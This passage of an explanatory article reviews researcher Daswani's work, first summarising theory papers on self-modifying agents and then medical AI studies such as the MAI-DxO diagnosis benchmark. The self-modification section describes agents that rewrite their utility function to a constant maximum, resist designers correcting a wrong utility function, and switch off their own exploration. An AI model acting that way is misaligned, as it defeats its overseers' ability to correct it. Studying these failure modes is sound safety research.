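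Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, doubts that we should look for valenced experience in a training signal. In the simplest kind of training, the reward changes a network's weights only after the network has processed an input. The reward doesn't affect how the network processes that input, so it can't be part of an experience of it. The same reasoning would apply to a TD error that only updates weights. Butlin considers the part of the Go program AlphaGo that evaluates board positions a more plausible candidate, and it works without further learning. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is about language models, and treats welfare-like states as a safety issue because they would affect behaviour whatever the models' moral status.

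### Agents that can change themselves

An agent that lowers its expectations to become happier is modifying itself. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter studied the general problem of self-modification in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings backed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

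Everitt and colleagues started from Steve Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. They wanted to know when this holds. In their model, the agent has a utility function that scores each history between 0 and 1. For a reinforcement learning agent, the score is the latest reward. Every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step, which can always be its current one. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. Q-learning, for example, is a fixed rule for turning histories into actions, even though its table of values changes.

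Their running example is an agent that plays chess by typing in its moves. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses this command depends on how it calculates the value of its future, and Daswani and his coauthors distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it changes. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that the modified policy will choose its actions.

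To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose γ is 0.9, proper play earns an average utility of 0.6 per move, and an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0.1. A steady utility of x per move is then worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, from the next move on.

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it assumes | Value of keeping its goal | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
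| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a theorem. Setting the utility to 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no other choice can score higher. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous case because the agent may care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, so it may modify itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

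The main result is a theorem about realistic agents. If the agent's initial policy is optimal according to the realistic calculation, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally according to the original utility function. The proof shows, step by step, that a policy that would act worse at the next step lowers the value of the action that selects it, so an optimal agent doesn't select it. Bill Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties at random, and allows harmless changes such as faster code.

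The authors call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because they define performance as exactly what the realistic calculation measures. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program so that it reports wins, since that would change the agent's input but not its utility function.

The assumptions are also strong. The agent knows what each modification would do to it, and it always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world don't take modifications as such into account. The authors say an important next step is to consider agents that need to learn the effects of modifications.

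Even when everything works, a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a wrong utility function, for the same reason that it doesn't change the function itself. An agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also switch off its own exploration, because trying out actions usually lowers its utility somewhat.

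### What happens when the agent is imperfect

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption of a perfect agent and considers four kinds of imperfection. Three are fairly safe. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor loses some value, but no more than it could have lost if it could not modify itself, and the loss does not grow with time.

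Imperfect optimisation is much worse. Suppose that an agent's decisions can fall short of the best available by up to ε. It may then accept a modification that costs ε in today's terms. Because the agent discounts the future, a much larger loss far ahead can look that small today. Tětek and colleagues show that the worst-case loss at step t is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this starts at 0.01 and reaches 10, the total value available, at step 67. By their other formulas, an error of 0.01 in the utility function reduces the value by at most 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in the beliefs reduces it by at most about 1.65, however long the agent runs.

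These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser will decay like this. They also leave out any way for people to correct the agent. But the guarantee in the 2016 paper does not apply to an agent that is only close to perfect, and all real systems are imperfect optimisers.

Daswani seems to have published no statement on AI risk in his own name. His known positions are those he shares with his coauthors, and the closest he came to taking a personal one was helping to found PETRL. The commenter in the 2019 thread noted that Filan, Shlegeris, Leike and Tomasik were all doing research related to AI safety by then, while Daswani was working for a cybersecurity company in Australia.

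## What has he published since leaving the university?

Daswani may have produced other work between his 2016 and 2023 papers, since dblp doesn't cover patents or most talks. Three of the four later papers list his affiliation as Google, and the other lists Microsoft AI. The publication dates don't show when he moved, because the last Google paper came out in July 2025, a month after the Microsoft one.

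### Pulse waves, plots and radar

Daswani was one of three equal first authors on *Predicting Cardiovascular Disease Risk using Photoplethysmography and Deep Learning* (Weng, Baur and colleagues, 2023). Doctors can estimate a person's risk of heart disease from age, sex, smoking, weight, height and blood pressure, but health workers in poorer countries often lack the equipment or training to measure the last three. The researchers asked whether a pulse signal could replace those three measurements. The signal comes from a sensor that shines light into the skin and records how the volume of blood changes with each heartbeat.

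The data came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A neural network reduced each pulse wave to a few numbers. A standard survival model then combined these with heart rate, age, sex and smoking to predict the chance of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death within ten years. On 54,856 people whom the authors had kept out of training, the new score had a C-statistic of 71.1%, against 70.9% for the usual measurements. (The C-statistic is the share of pairs in which the person who has an event first also has the higher predicted risk. Guessing gives 50%.)

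But age, sex and smoking alone reach 69.1%. The authors treated scores within 2.5 points as equally good, and that margin is larger than the total gain from adding weight, height and blood pressure. Comparing the scores at the same rate of false alarms gives better evidence for the pulse signal. The new score then caught 67.9% of the people who went on to have an event and the usual one caught 67.7%, while the score without pulse data caught fewer. The authors want to use the new score in poorer countries, with signals from phones, but they haven't yet shown that it works there. UK Biobank participants don't represent those countries, and the signals came from clinical pulse oximeters.

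In *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024) studied how to present a long record so that a system can use it, a question closer to Daswani's thesis. Fifteen seconds of data from a six-channel motion sensor, sampled 128 times a second, contains 11,520 numbers. Language models handle long lists of decimals badly, but many can also process images. They gave models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families the same data as text or as a plot, with no extra training.

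The tasks ranged from naming the type of a curve to telling a real fall from a near fall. Plots did better than text in 38 of 42 comparisons. When GPT-4o had ten examples, its F1 score on falls (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 0.50 higher with plots. Plots were also cheaper. For example, one question about a person's activity, with its examples, cost about 3 cents as images and 32 cents as text.

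GPT-4o did better with text than with plots when it had to match a quadratic curve to its derivative, a task that requires attention to exact values. Daswani and his coauthors don't claim that their approach beats specialised models. GPT-4o with plots detected 92% of falls and correctly ruled out 81% of non-falls, while an older classifier built for the task scored 96% on both measures. The researchers didn't investigate why plots help, and newer models may handle raw numbers better.

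The third Google paper, *UWB Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring* (Gruzewska, Rao and colleagues, 2025), with Daswani as last author, is about measuring heart rate without contact. Radar can detect the chest moving with each heartbeat, but breathing moves the chest about 20 times as much. The researchers had 980 hours of recordings from the radar in Google's Nest Hub, placed beside sleepers' beds, but only 37 hours from ultra-wideband (UWB) radar, which uses a type of chip already in many phones.

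They made the Nest Hub data cruder to resemble the other signal, keeping one antenna and one distance band and adding noise. They trained a network on this data, then continued training it on the small dataset. Its average error was 4.1 beats per minute, within the 5-beat limit of the consumer standard they cite, against 5.4 for a network trained only on the small dataset. But for heart rates above 90 beats per minute, which made up only 2% of their data, the error was 14 to 19 beats. The participants were also sitting still, and the radar was on a circuit board instead of inside a phone.

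### Diagnosis as a sequence of choices

In the Microsoft paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) treat medical diagnosis as a problem much like the Tiger problem, in which an agent can accept a penalty to get more information or commit to an answer that ends the episode. They trace the approach to the Bayesian diagnosis programs of the 1960s and later, not to RL, and their system doesn't learn from reward. Daswani is one of the paper's six equal first contributors.

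Their benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The person or program making the diagnosis first sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests, or give a final diagnosis. Most benchmarks for medical AI instead provide all the findings at once.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole article, including the diagnosis, and reveals only what the other side asks for. If the article doesn't contain a result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, but this showed which lines of inquiry the original doctors hadn't followed.

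A second model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians graded 112 diagnoses to check the Judge and disagreed with it on five, mostly because they thought it was too strict.

Each visit costs $300, which covers any number of questions until the next test. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

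The authors' own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them, and Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests if a cheaper one would do. Dr. Checklist checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on the next step. In the budgeted version, the panel also gets the estimated price of its tests and can cancel them. The most accurate version, the ensemble, runs several panels separately and has another panel choose the final diagnosis.

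### One case from start to finish

Nori and colleagues include a full transcript for a case that the journal published on 26 June 2025. They ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, so the model couldn't have learned the answer from the article. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. She had thickened soft tissue at the back of the abdomen, in the middle of the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels.

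MAI-DxO began with three rounds of five questions. The answers showed that she had been breathless for two months, and had also been very thirsty and passing a lot of urine. One of her medicines was desmopressin, which she had started eight days earlier. According to the Gatekeeper's answer to a follow-up question, she was taking it because specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that causes heavy urination. Scans had shown the thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

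The panel now had three candidates: IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can thicken tissue in this way; Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the organs; and lymphoma. The panel ordered cheap blood tests first. The patient's IgG4 level was normal, so the panel ranked Erdheim-Chester disease first and IgG4-related disease last.

The panel then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidneys, which showed foamy histiocytes with the expected markers; X-rays of the leg bones, which showed hardened bone on both sides; and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene, which was positive. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease and repeated the diagnosis when automatically prompted to confirm it.

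The transcript labels 12 of the Gatekeeper's 21 answers as synthetic, including the list of medicines, the IgG4 level, the biopsy description and the X-rays. The mutation result came from the article, so the diagnosis didn't depend on synthetic findings alone. But the Gatekeeper had the diagnosis when it generated the synthetic answers, and they may be closer to the textbook than a real patient's results. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly problematic, and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Their review is good evidence against obvious leaks, but it doesn't show that the synthetic findings are as messy as real ones.

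### Accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, to work through the newest 56 cases in the same way. The AI systems worked through all 304 cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
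| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% on the same 56 cases the physicians were given, and the best physician scored 41%, so the different sets of cases don't explain the gap.

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the language model, not the panel. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's o3 was already 59 points ahead. Without a budget, the panel adds about 3 points, which isn't statistically significant, but it cuts the cost by 40%. With a budget, it matches the accuracy of o3 alone for less than a third of the cost. The ensemble's gain in accuracy is significant, but it costs nearly as much as o3 alone because its cost includes the tests that all its panels order. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

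One case shows where the savings come from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 named an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

### Were the physicians given a fair test?

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced the results for Microsoft and stressed that MAI-DxO was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test conditions were artificial because the physicians had restricted access to textbooks and other normal aids. Nori and colleagues had told them not to use search engines or other online sources because a search could have turned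 up the original article and its answer. That is a sensible reason, but it means the physicians' 20% score measures what generalists can do from memory. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case.

All 21 doctors were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this. They also argue that nobody could master the whole range of cases, and ask whether AI should instead be compared with a hospital's full team of generalists and specialists. They didn't run that comparison, which I think would be more useful for patients with diseases this rare.

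The cases themselves are a bigger problem, because the journal picks them for being difficult and instructive. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raised the doctors' old warning about finding zebras (rare diseases) and not recognising horses (common ones). Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure false positives. A system that does well on these cases might still order biopsies for people who have nothing serious.

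The costs are also rough. They leave out a test's risks, discomfort and delays, and prices differ between countries and hospitals. The authors reply that the comparison still holds because the same prices apply to everyone. That answers the objection about prices, but a biopsy and a scan at the same price are not equally hard on the patient.

### What came later

In April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study of a different system, OpenAI's o1 working alone. Some of their tests used records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. With the information available at triage, it gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This makes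 it less likely that the Microsoft result depends on rare diseases or made-up findings. But the model worked only from text, and epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients.

Another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, was less favourable. According to a blog post by the company M3 Global Research, they found that language models tend to settle on one diagnosis too early when several are possible, and concluded that the models aren't ready to make clinical decisions alone. Dr. Challenger's role in MAI-DxO is to prevent it from settling on a diagnosis too early.

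A peer-reviewed paper on MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, addresses some of the objections. This time the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. MAI-DxO was still more than twice as accurate, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The story quotes King and Nori but doesn't list the paper's authors, so it is unclear from the story whether Daswani worked on this version.

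EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that MAI-DxO scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases. If "more than twice" refers to the 83%, the physicians scored at most about 41%. That would be up to double the 2025 figure and would suggest that the missing aids had mattered, though other changes to the study could also explain a rise.

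The test was a simulation with estimated costs, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) also notes, and it didn't measure whether patients did better. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess, will test how well MAI-DxO triages people in emergency department waiting rooms.
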